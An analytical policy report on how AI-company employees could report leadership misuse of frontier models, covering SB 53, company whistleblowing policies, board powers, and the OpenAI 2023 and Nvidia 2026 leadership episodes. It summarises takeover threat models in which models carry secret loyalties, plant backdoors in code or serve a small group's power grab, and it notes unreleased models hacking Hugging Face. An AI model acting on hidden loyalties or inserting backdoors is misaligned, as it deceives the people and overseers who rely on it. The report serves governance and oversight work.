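# Who could act on an AI employee's warning that leaders are misusing a frontier model

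## What would an employee be reporting, and what must a recipient be able to do?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models, and their leaders decide what each model does before anyone outside can use it. Leadership misuse occurs when those leaders use a model, or conceal facts about it, for ends they have no right to pursue. An employee who discovers it could warn a director, a state attorney general, the European Commission, a prosecutor, a member of Congress or a reporter. These recipients differ widely in what they could do next.

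*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can support many applications. The report's examples of frontier models from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken. Because the frontier moves so quickly, each statute has to set its own threshold for the models it covers.

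### The months before release

A company may use a model internally for months before it sells access to anyone. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. The commercial reason is that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, and a model that can do part of their job helps the company build the next model sooner. A company can use this to extend its lead, and a public release gives some of that advantage away. Stix and colleagues expected companies to cut back on releases for this reason, and thought that some models might only ever be used internally.

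Safety has since become a second reason to keep models internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The people who spoke to Mills feared that humans would lose control of the models and that executives would put profit ahead of safety. They did not accuse anyone of using a model for private ends. But keeping the strongest models internal, even for safety, lengthens the period in which misuse by leaders would be hardest to see.

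Misuse of a model before its release would be hard to see because so few people are looking. Once a model is public, customers, academics and hostile users probe it, and some publish what they find. Before release, the people in a position to notice misuse are the engineers who run the model, the staff who read its usage logs, and the safety and security teams. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) similarly argues that in a hypothetical project run by the US government, technical teams who work directly with the models will learn of a risk first. It lists misuse by a model's own developers among the dangers during the period of internal use. The victim of a computer intrusion might detect it, but an investigator would probably need the company's own records to trace it back to an executive's instruction.

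Companies do disclose some information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers describe how they have used a model and expect to use it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) find that neither text specifies what a developer must disclose about internal deployments. They propose that companies also disclose roughly how many employees can use an internal model, how senior those employees are, and which uses the company prohibits. These details would help an investigator who already suspected misuse. But the company would still write the disclosures, and a chief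 executive who was misusing a model would probably not report it in them.

Outside testers get a closer look, usually by agreement with the company. Charnock and colleagues report that a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Monitoring Anthropic's executives would be a separate assignment, which the executives would have to approve.

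### Fewer people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the most serious version of this concern. It starts from the premise that nobody has ever seized power alone. A would-be autocrat needs soldiers, officials, engineers and analysts, and any of them can refuse, stall or tell others. That dependence is a check on power even where formal checks are weak. AI systems that can do the same work would weaken it, because a few people could direct labour that once needed the consent of thousands.

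The three researchers describe several ways this could happen. The head of an institution could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the head. Developers could give a model a secret loyalty that carries over to the systems it helps build. Or a small group could keep for itself the models that are best at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

The plausibility of this argument depends on how much of a coup AI can carry out. Taking over a state requires physical force and at least grudging obedience from the public. The argument also assumes AI systems well beyond those of 2025. Rival companies with comparable models might obstruct an attempt. Companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, although the people who control the training can produce a version that does not refuse.

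A much smaller claim is enough to make an employee's warning matter. An executive who wanted to read a regulator's email would once have had to recruit skilled hackers and trust them to keep quiet. With a capable enough model, the executive might need only access to it and one engineer to remove its safeguards. The technical part no longer looks far-fetched. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although that was a safety failure and not something an executive ordered. A scheme that needs fewer accomplices also has fewer witnesses, and the engineer who removed the safeguards may be the only person who could report it.

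### Four hypothetical cases

The four cases below are invented. They differ mainly in how clearly the conduct breaks a law, which strongly affects who can respond.

In the break-in case, a chief executive has an unreleased model penetrate the systems of a critic or a regulator and copy what it finds. This is plainly unlawful under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and take information from it. A person who directs software to do this has no obvious defence on the grounds that the software carried out the intrusion.

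In the concealment case, a company's own testers find that a model gives substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The leaders suppress the finding and publish a statement that the model is safe. SB 53 forbids the developers it covers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so this too is unlawful if the company and the danger fall within the statute's definitions. The case is clear because the statement is false. A decision to stop testing before anyone found anything alarming might be just as dangerous, but it would be much harder to call illegal.

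The hidden-loyalty case, in which a few leaders have a model trained to serve them secretly after deployment, is less clear-cut. The model might slant its advice to government officials in the leaders' favour, or leave them a backdoor in the software it writes for customers. The training alone does not clearly fit any familiar offence. Selling the model as an honest product looks like fraud, and using a backdoor would bring in computer-crime law, but by then the model has been released. A halt would do the most good during training, but an employee who reports then does so when the law is least clear and the loyalty may be hard to demonstrate.

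Finally, in the private-use case, leaders reserve a model without safeguards for their own political advantage. They have it study legislators' public records for weaknesses, plan lobbying campaigns and draft messages for each voter. The model hacks nobody, and the leaders publish no lies. Using company property without the board's consent might break company law, and giving the work to a candidate might break election law, but in this case the board has agreed and no campaign receives anything. The leaders therefore break no clear law. The case should still be included, even though no prosecutor would take it, because it is a small version of the exclusive access that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar.

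### The four tests

Whether a recipient could do anything useful about such a case depends on authority, speed, technical understanding and independence of the accused.

Authority is the lawful ability to make something happen at the company, and it is really three powers:

- the power to demand information, such as usage logs, test results and the testimony of staff;
- the power to order a halt to a model's training, use or release;
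- the power to remove or punish people.

A recipient may have one of these powers without the others. An agency that can demand logs but cannot order a halt may see the misuse in some detail without being able to stop it. Punishment usually comes after the harm, so in an emergency it helps mostly as a deterrent.

The power to order a halt is the most contested of the three. *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, by Wiblin, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took the case to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk and prove that no milder measure would work. The order would lapse after 45 days, and renewing it would require proving the whole case again. Wiblin criticizes the bill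 but grants that Anthropic has reason to distrust an administration with wide discretion over AI companies. The draft was also aimed at catastrophic risk, and an executive who reads a critic's email, or who plans a lobbying campaign with a private model, is not obviously creating an imminent catastrophe. Even a power to halt training in an emergency might therefore not apply to most misuse by leaders.

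Speed means acting before the harm is complete or the evidence is gone, which takes more than fast delivery of the warning. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a channel the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, but someone with the authority to act still had to decide what to do. A model could copy a mailbox in an afternoon, whereas a recipient that must first open an inquiry, hire experts and go to court may need months.

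Technical understanding is the ability to tell misuse from ordinary work and to know what would stop it. AI companies routinely have models attack computer systems to test their abilities, so a log that shows a model probing a network could record a crime or an authorised exercise. The recipient has to know which further records would show which it was. It also has to know what to halt, since an order to close one user account does little if the executive can start another copy of the model.

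A recipient is independent if the accused cannot steer its response. It is not independent if the accused appoints it, pays it or can dismiss it. It can also lack independence because it relies on the accused for access to the model or for the facts.

The break-in case shows that a recipient can have some of these abilities and lack others. An outside evaluator might read the logs and recognise an intrusion within hours, but it cannot compel the company to hand over more, and the company can end its access. A prosecutor can investigate the crime and is independent of the chief executive, but may need weeks to obtain the records and an expert to explain them. A director might be able to act within a day, but might also be a close friend of the chief executive. The chief executive may be reading the mail of the regulator whose systems the model penetrated, in which case an employee's report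 to that regulator would also reach the chief executive.

### Protecting the reporter and empowering the recipient

Public debate about AI whistleblowers has mostly been about protecting them. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish an employee for making. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, an employee who suffers retaliation can usually sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or get the job back. These remedies concern only the employee and the employer, so they do not give the agency that received the report any new power over the model or require the agency to act.

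Protection still matters, because a recipient cannot act on a warning that an employee was too afraid to give. Employees have some reason to be afraid. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in late 2026, and Wiblin thought the reasons it gave them were weak and probably a pretext. OpenAI later said there had been a larger breach of trust, but did not say exactly what it was. A law against retaliation would help people in that position only if they were fired because of a protected disclosure.

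LawAI describes whistleblower laws as "essentially an information-gathering authority". These laws help information reach people, but don't ensure that those people can act on it. They could fully protect an employee who reports to an agency that can do nothing, but not one who tells a newspaper whose story makes the company stop.

In the private-use case, the employee may lack both protection and a recipient with power. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report a violation of a law or regulation, either to a government agency or within the company. LawAI points out that this leaves out conduct that is dangerous but lawful. SB 53 fills part of that gap for certain employees and certain catastrophic risks, but a political advantage gained with a private model is unlikely to count as such a risk. An agency that enforces laws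 can also do little if nobody has broken one.

Hastings-Woodhouse draws the same distinction in proposing a dissent channel for technical staff, which should resolve concerns and not merely record them. The proposal pairs the channel with a board of technical experts, to which Congress would give binding authority over the project's main decisions. LawAI is more tentative about what the recipient should do. It recommends a hotline or a government office charged with receiving disclosures, processing them "and perhaps responding" to them.

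## Can an anonymous report reach the directors when the chief executive is accused?

California already requires the largest AI companies to run an internal channel through which employees can report a danger anonymously, and the directors eventually hear about it. The directors are the only people inside a company who outrank its chief executive. But a report will probably pass through staff who work for the chief executive before it reaches the directors, and California's law does not prevent that.

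### What SB 53 requires

The duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, identified OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both conditions. The true number is probably higher, since companies rarely publish how much computing power they use.

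Such a company must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can report anonymously. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need only a good-faith belief that the information points to a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or to a breach of the act's transparency rules. The company then has to:

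- send the reporter a monthly update on the status of the investigation and on what the company has done in response;
- share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

If the report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company's quarterly duty to share it does not apply to that person. However, the exception doesn't forbid anyone to tell the accused. The other directors may still wait up to three months for the report, and the company must also share it with the other officers, many of whom the chief executive probably appointed.

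The break-in case may not qualify for the process. SB 53 treats a model's cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a chief executive who orders an intrusion is overseeing it. The concealment case fits better because the false safety statement directly violates SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI thinks employees outside the covered group can most likely also use the channel, at least to report violations of law, but it is not yet clear whether companies will give them access.

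The legislature did not define "reasonable". The Institute for Law & AI points out that the in-house legal team, or even an executive whom a report might accuse, could run the channel. The act does not require an outside operator or an independent investigator, and it sets no rules on confidentiality. Its wording suggests that the company must share the disclosures themselves with the directors, but a company might argue that a summary is enough. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for several other breaches of SB 53, but not for an inadequate internal process, so the meaning of "reasonable" may stay unsettled unless an employee sues.

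### From the hotline to the boardroom

The Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI (2026) revised in January, is detailed enough to trace how a report would be handled. Suppose an engineer uses it to report the break-in case, with a regulator as the victim.

Employees can report anonymously, in writing or by voice, through OpenAI's Integrity Line. The line's web address is not on OpenAI's own domain, so an outside vendor probably hosts the software, but OpenAI's Compliance team manages the line and aims to acknowledge reports within two business days. If the head of Compliance answers to the chief executive, directly or through the general counsel, the chief executive could hear of the report on the first day. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed the policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and found it unclear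 whether the Compliance team is independent of lawyers, personnel staff and executives.

Compliance then has to classify the report, which determines how it is handled. OpenAI investigates "misconduct", which includes improper access to systems. For an "AI safety concern", Compliance and subject-matter experts instead ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that it is a business decision already made with appropriate involvement, or they may pass it to senior leadership, an internal advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. Even an honest reviewer could close the concealment case as a properly made business decision, because a chief executive is ordinarily one of the right people to decide whether a model is safe to release.

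A misconduct report goes to an investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security, after someone has confirmed that there is no conflict of interest. When the accused is the chief executive, it is hard to see who inside the company could pass that check. The legal department has a similar problem. Its client is the company, but it takes its day-to-day instructions from executives, and its lawyers might sincerely advise a slow, narrow inquiry to limit the company's liability.

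The investigator collects documents and interviews people. Requesting the model's usage logs would alert whoever keeps them, and interviewing the chief executive would alert the chief executive. An investigator who secures a copy of the logs before interviewing anyone therefore gives the accused less chance to delete evidence.

When the investigation ends, the investigator discusses the findings with personnel staff and others who need to know, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. If the chief executive is accused, that can only sensibly mean the board, but the policy has no provision for this and no separate route for reports against executives. On the page that introduces the policy, OpenAI (2026) says only that "certain issues" may go to the board's Audit Committee. Someone below the board therefore decides whether the directors hear of the report, and in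 what words. That person could change "the chief executive broke into a regulator's network" to "an employee questioned the authorisation for a security exercise", and a director who read this in a long quarterly summary would have little reason to look into it.

OpenAI promises the reporter an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and a notice when it closes the case. AIWI noted that this falls short of SB 53's monthly updates, and that the policy does not commit OpenAI to quarterly reports to directors or to a separate process for misconduct by senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things without having written them down. The updates are useful partly because a month of vague replies gives the engineer a reason to take the report outside the company.

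### What the other companies publish

Anthropic has published part of its whistleblowing policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules for powerful models. Employees can report anonymously through a tool from NAVEX, an outside compliance firm. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about that officer go to the company's president.

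This rule is clearer than OpenAI's, but it does not solve the problem of an accused chief executive. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and AIWI's account mentions no further route around them. Other kinds of misconduct come under policies that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists an emergency alert system and a forum for general safety concerns, but offers anonymity only in the channel for reporting breaches of the scaling policy.

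Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy when AIWI checked in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that the code of conduct of Google's parent, Alphabet, covers DeepMind's staff, and that Meta's code refers to a whistleblowing policy and the company runs an integrity line. According to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI told the institute that it has a policy but has not released it. Without the full policies, outsiders can't tell with any confidence who at these three companies would open a report about the chief executive.

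The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored policies on what the institute could find or what companies told it. On items marked out of 10, Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. These scores predate OpenAI's revision of its policy and Anthropic's publication of its own. Google's score is also hard to reconcile with a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies, cited in AIWI's *AI Companies*, which put Google among the bottom three. Such ratings depend heavily on the criteria, and a policy can score well without providing any way to handle an accusation against the top executive.

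Since July 2025, AIWI has run a campaign, now with more than 35 signatories, for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It also wants them to publish figures on how the systems perform, such as the number of reports, the complaints of retaliation and the share of people who made reports and have since left. AIWI argues that a policy contains no trade secrets, and that companies such as ASML and Heineken already publish theirs. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that, according to AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Koch would not name the company. Alphabet and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

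When a policy is public, an employee can read it without asking a colleague for it. One insider told AIWI in an anonymous survey that asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing.

### How anonymity fails

OpenAI states that it cannot access the metadata of an anonymous report to identify its author. That may well be true, but the content of the report can still reveal who wrote it. If only six people knew that the model had attacked a regulator's network, the chief executive has six names to consider, and in the break-in case there may be only one engineer. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who reported, especially if they open the channel only to covered employees. SB 53 does not explicitly bar companies from trying.

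The company's ordinary records can narrow down who sent an anonymous report. If the report cites a particular test result, the access log shows who opened that file shortly before the report arrived. An employee could leave out such details, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. If an investigator asks follow-up questions through the anonymous line, each useful answer reveals more about what the reporter could have known.

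Writing style is weaker evidence of who wrote a report, but an AI company has years of its employees' messages, and its models are good at comparing text. Paraphrasing the report would help hide the author, unless the employee does it with the company's own model, which would leave a record of the draft.

An employee whom the company identifies may also have less protection than expected. SB 53 lets anyone in the covered group with a good-faith belief use the internal process, but it bans retaliation only if the employee had "reasonable cause" for the belief. The Institute for Law & AI notes that someone could use the channel as intended, lose their anonymity and still have no claim under that section.

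### The case for reporting inside, and AIWI's objections

Companies have legitimate reasons to want reports to come to them first. They hold the logs, employ the people who understand them and can shut a model down without going to court. OpenAI argues that resolving safety concerns often takes a lot of context. Transformer adds that a trusted channel can catch problems early and make staff less likely to take documents elsewhere, while executives fear that looser rules would give employees cover to release trade secrets.

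AIWI cites some evidence from other industries, a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, but this is a correlation, and well-run firms may simply attract more reports. The study also mostly concerns misconduct that leaders would want to discover. AIWI advises insiders who are deciding whether to report internally to consider how likely it is that senior management is unaware of the problem, but when leaders are misusing a model, at least some of senior management already knows.

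AIWI doesn't oppose internal channels, but it urges employees to see an independent lawyer before using one for anything serious. It warns that a company's promises may not be enforceable, that company lawyers owe their duty to the company, and that the federal Dodd-Frank Act does not protect someone who reports only internally. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), Koch and two co-authors have since pointed to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

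AIWI's statistics are less persuasive than its legal points. AIWI reports that 75% of successful cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 began with an internal report, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the commission documented involved people who had first reported internally. If most people report internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too. Employers also can't punish someone for reporting to an agency if they never learn of the report. The gap between the two figures suggests some extra danger in reporting internally, but the two groups of cases are too different to show how much.

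### Audit committees and letters to directors

Federal law offers a better model for reaching directors, though it covers a narrower subject. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds in which senior executives had falsified their companies' accounts. Section 301 requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to set up procedures for receiving complaints about accounting and auditing, including confidential, anonymous ones from employees. The committee's members must be independent directors, and they can hire their own lawyers at the company's expense.

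SB 53 makes the company responsible for providing an anonymous channel, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley gives that responsibility to an audit committee of directors who don't work for the chief executive. The committee can still have compliance staff run the hotline and sort the complaints, so the same employees may handle a report under either law. But it can also choose an outside operator that sends any accusation against an executive straight to the committee's chair. Alphabet and Meta are listed companies and already have such committees. OpenAI and Anthropic were still planning stock-market listings in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Even after a listing, the channel Sarbanes-Oxley requires would cover the break-in case only if the break-in affected the accounts, for instance because someone had disguised its cost.

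An employee could also bypass the hotline, the investigator and the summary by writing directly to an independent director, but legal protection for doing so is less certain. SB 53 protects a covered employee's report to "a person with authority over the covered employee". A board has authority over everyone in the company, but the act leaves open whether one independent director, acting alone, counts as such a person.

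## Can a board remove or restrain the leader it oversees?

An independent director who receives an employee's letter can do little alone, because a board acts by majority vote. If enough colleagues agree, the board can dismiss the chief executive the same day, faster than any outside recipient could. Keeping the chief executive out has proved harder. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and Nvidia's accepted its chief executive's resignation in November 2026, but both men were back within two weeks.

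### What directors can order

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law defines what their directors can do. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. It can normally dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct, although the company may then owe them money under their contract. Unless the company's rules require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can pass a decision. On a board of nine, five directors could therefore meet by phone and three of them could decide the matter.

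The board's general power over the company's business lets it preserve records and suspend someone's login, though the statute does not mention either. In the break-in case, the board could put the chief executive on leave during an investigation and tell the head of security to copy the model's usage logs and cut off the chief executive's access to the model. It could also have the model shut down. The board could do all of this without a court's approval or a finding of guilt.

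The chief executive usually sits on the board and would ordinarily hear about a meeting in advance. Directors can act in writing without a meeting, but only if all of them consent, so the chief executive could block that. A special committee avoids both problems. The board can give nearly all its powers to a committee of one or more directors, which can then meet privately and hire its own lawyers and technical experts. However, the full board has to create the committee, which is much easier before anyone has accused the chief executive.

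Directors also cannot remove a fellow director from an ordinary company's board. The Delaware statute gives that power to the shareholders. A chief executive who loses the job may therefore keep a seat and a vote on the board that is investigating them.

### Why a warning changes the directors' position

Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions, but they do expect directors to monitor the company. The rule comes from Chancellor William Allen's 1996 opinion in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to settle matters arising from alleged kickbacks to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the business. Allen approved a settlement of their suit and thought it very unlikely that a court would have found the directors at fault, since they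 had taken legal advice and the company had audited its own compliance. But he also wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has reporting systems that bring them timely, accurate information about whether it is obeying the law (quoted by the law firm Simpson Thacher, 2020).

Directors can breach this duty by having no such system or by ignoring what they learn from it. Either way, a plaintiff must show bad faith, for instance that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored red flags, as the law firm Goodwin (2019) explains.

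Plaintiffs can sometimes get past that barrier, as they did in the Delaware Supreme Court case *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Its managers reported to the board on general operations but, according to JD Supra, decided for themselves whether to cover food safety. The court held that this was not enough for a subject it called "mission critical" and let the shareholders' suit proceed, without deciding whether the directors were liable. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats the courts' description of such claims as possibly the hardest to win in corporate law.

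*Marchand* did not concern AI, but controlling what its models do is probably as central to a frontier AI company as food safety is to an ice-cream maker. If so, a company that lets its compliance staff decide which accusations reach the board is uncomfortably similar to Blue Bell.

An employee's letter matters mainly as a red flag. Once each director has a dated letter making a specific allegation, the directors can no longer honestly say they did not know about it. If they do nothing and the allegation proves true, the letter is evidence of bad faith. The letter also weakens another defence. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them, but it is hard to rely in good faith on an accused chief executive's own denial. A vague letter, such as one that says only "I am worried about how the model is being used", has much less effect because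 it contains little that directors could be faulted for ignoring.

Even after a specific warning, directors who investigate honestly and reach the wrong answer have probably met their duty. Shareholders enforce the duty by suing, usually after the harm has occurred. Because the duty is mostly about obeying the law, it is strongest in the break-in and concealment cases and weak in the private-use case, where the directors would already have approved most of what they read in a letter.

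### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman the president and chairman, and Ilya Sutskever the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work for the company. A nonprofit controlled the business, so shareholders could not vote the directors out.

Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left. The three outside directors were only half of the six-member board, so Sutskever, one of the main accusers, provided the fourth vote that made the dismissal possible.

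Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). One of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. He sent a separate memo criticising Brockman.

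One allegation resembled a mild version of the concealment case. The memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a colleague thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to that colleague. He testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the board, or whether Altman had opposed it. He also had not questioned the other witnesses the memo named, and did not recall discussing with the other directors whether anyone should. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had believed Murati. The directors had a long memo that rested heavily on one person's account, though this does not show that the allegations were false. Altman told the jury in May 2026 that he was honest and did not accept the testimony that depicted him otherwise.

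On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Sutskever told Altman himself, Mollman (2023) reported. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive, and two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider.

The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would betray its mission. In Sutskever's account, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He also testified that the board spoke that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and the other directors were more open to it, but practical obstacles soon ruled it out.

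By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. By Wednesday 22 November, Altman had an agreement to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

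Taylor and Summers then oversaw an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI reported in a March 2024 summary that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about safety or finances. It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI did not release the full report, so outsiders cannot compare its findings with the memo. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but was too removed from the investigation to judge it. He still owned a stake in OpenAI at the time, and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees.

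### Why the dismissal did not last

One explanation is that the directors had a weak case and explained it badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Toner described the grounds as a pattern of behaviour, including resistance to the board's oversight, rather than a single cause. A board may well be right to dismiss a chief executive it can't believe. But a pattern of dozens of small episodes is hard to convey to hundreds of anxious employees in a day, and the directors barely tried.

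The other explanation is that the board could control who held the title of chief executive and not much else. It couldn't make the staff stay. Many of them owned equity whose value depended on the company surviving, and Microsoft's offer meant they could leave together and still have jobs. Sutskever's reversal is good evidence for this. He testified that he changed sides because he feared the company would collapse, and did not say he had decided the memo was wrong.

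Both explanations are probably true. The board's failure to explain the dismissal made the letter easy to sign, and the threat of mass resignation then left the directors with little bargaining power. The break-in case might have gone differently, because both Microsoft and employees who had seen a log of their chief executive's instructions to hack a regulator would have had a reason to hesitate. The hidden-loyalty case would be much closer to what OpenAI's board faced, because the evidence would be technical and disputed.

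The board also dismissed Altman immediately, when it could have put him on leave, preserved the records and questioned the witnesses first. Leave gives the accused time to rally support, and Sutskever feared this. In the break-in case, a committee could reduce that risk by quietly copying the logs before it told anyone, but there was no equivalent record of whether Altman had been candid.

### Nvidia in November 2026

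*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, and that the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. The accusations did not involve misuse of a model. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that train frontier models, and it has ordinary public shareholders.

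WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* reports that a petition to reinstate Huang began the next day and drew signatures from current and former staff, investors and Musk. On 17 November Huang said he would be honoured to return. The board's chairman replied the same day that the directors had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. The directors reinstated him on 23 November. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, confirms that this vote was also unanimous and that President Trump had publicly called for Huang's return the day before.

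Trump had also pressed the board privately. Mint's *Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia as CEO* reports that he told CNBC he had spoken "directly and indirectly" with the board, and Lau and colleagues write that Vice President Vance pressed the directors too. The board said that input from senior officials had satisfied it that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. That input could not settle whether a chief executive should have a relationship with an employee who reports to him, which was the question raised by the second report, if it was accurate. That report immediately preceded the resignation.

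The board faced financial pressure as well as pressure from the president. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, and its shares rose 31.5% on the day he came back. The directors owe a duty to shareholders, so they had a reason to reverse themselves even without a call from the White House. Outsiders can't tell how much each pressure mattered.

The Nvidia episode makes it harder to blame OpenAI's result entirely on a clumsy board. Nvidia's directors had opened an investigation and replaced Huang with an experienced finance chief, and their first decision was unanimous too. Huang also had no formal power over them. Yet he returned before the public had seen any investigation findings. An employee who takes evidence to the board may therefore still work at the company when the chief executive returns, and the chief executive may know who supplied it.

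### When the chief executive controls the votes

Huang owns about 3.6% of Nvidia. Outlook India's *I’m Going To Be A Better CEO* contrasts him with Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. Both hold special voting rights that give them effective control.

Companies usually create this kind of control with two classes of shares. At Meta, Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each, while those sold to the public carry one. A founder who held all the ten-vote shares in such a company could outvote everyone else combined by owning more than one-eleventh of all shares, or about 9.1%.

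In an ordinary Delaware company, the holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director, with or without a reason. There are exceptions, such as when directors serve staggered terms, but a controlling shareholder can usually replace the board eventually. Directors who dismissed a chief executive who controls the votes could therefore lose their seats, and their successors could reverse the decision. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's statute and the *Caremark* line of cases do not directly govern its directors, but they face the same problem because of Musk's votes.

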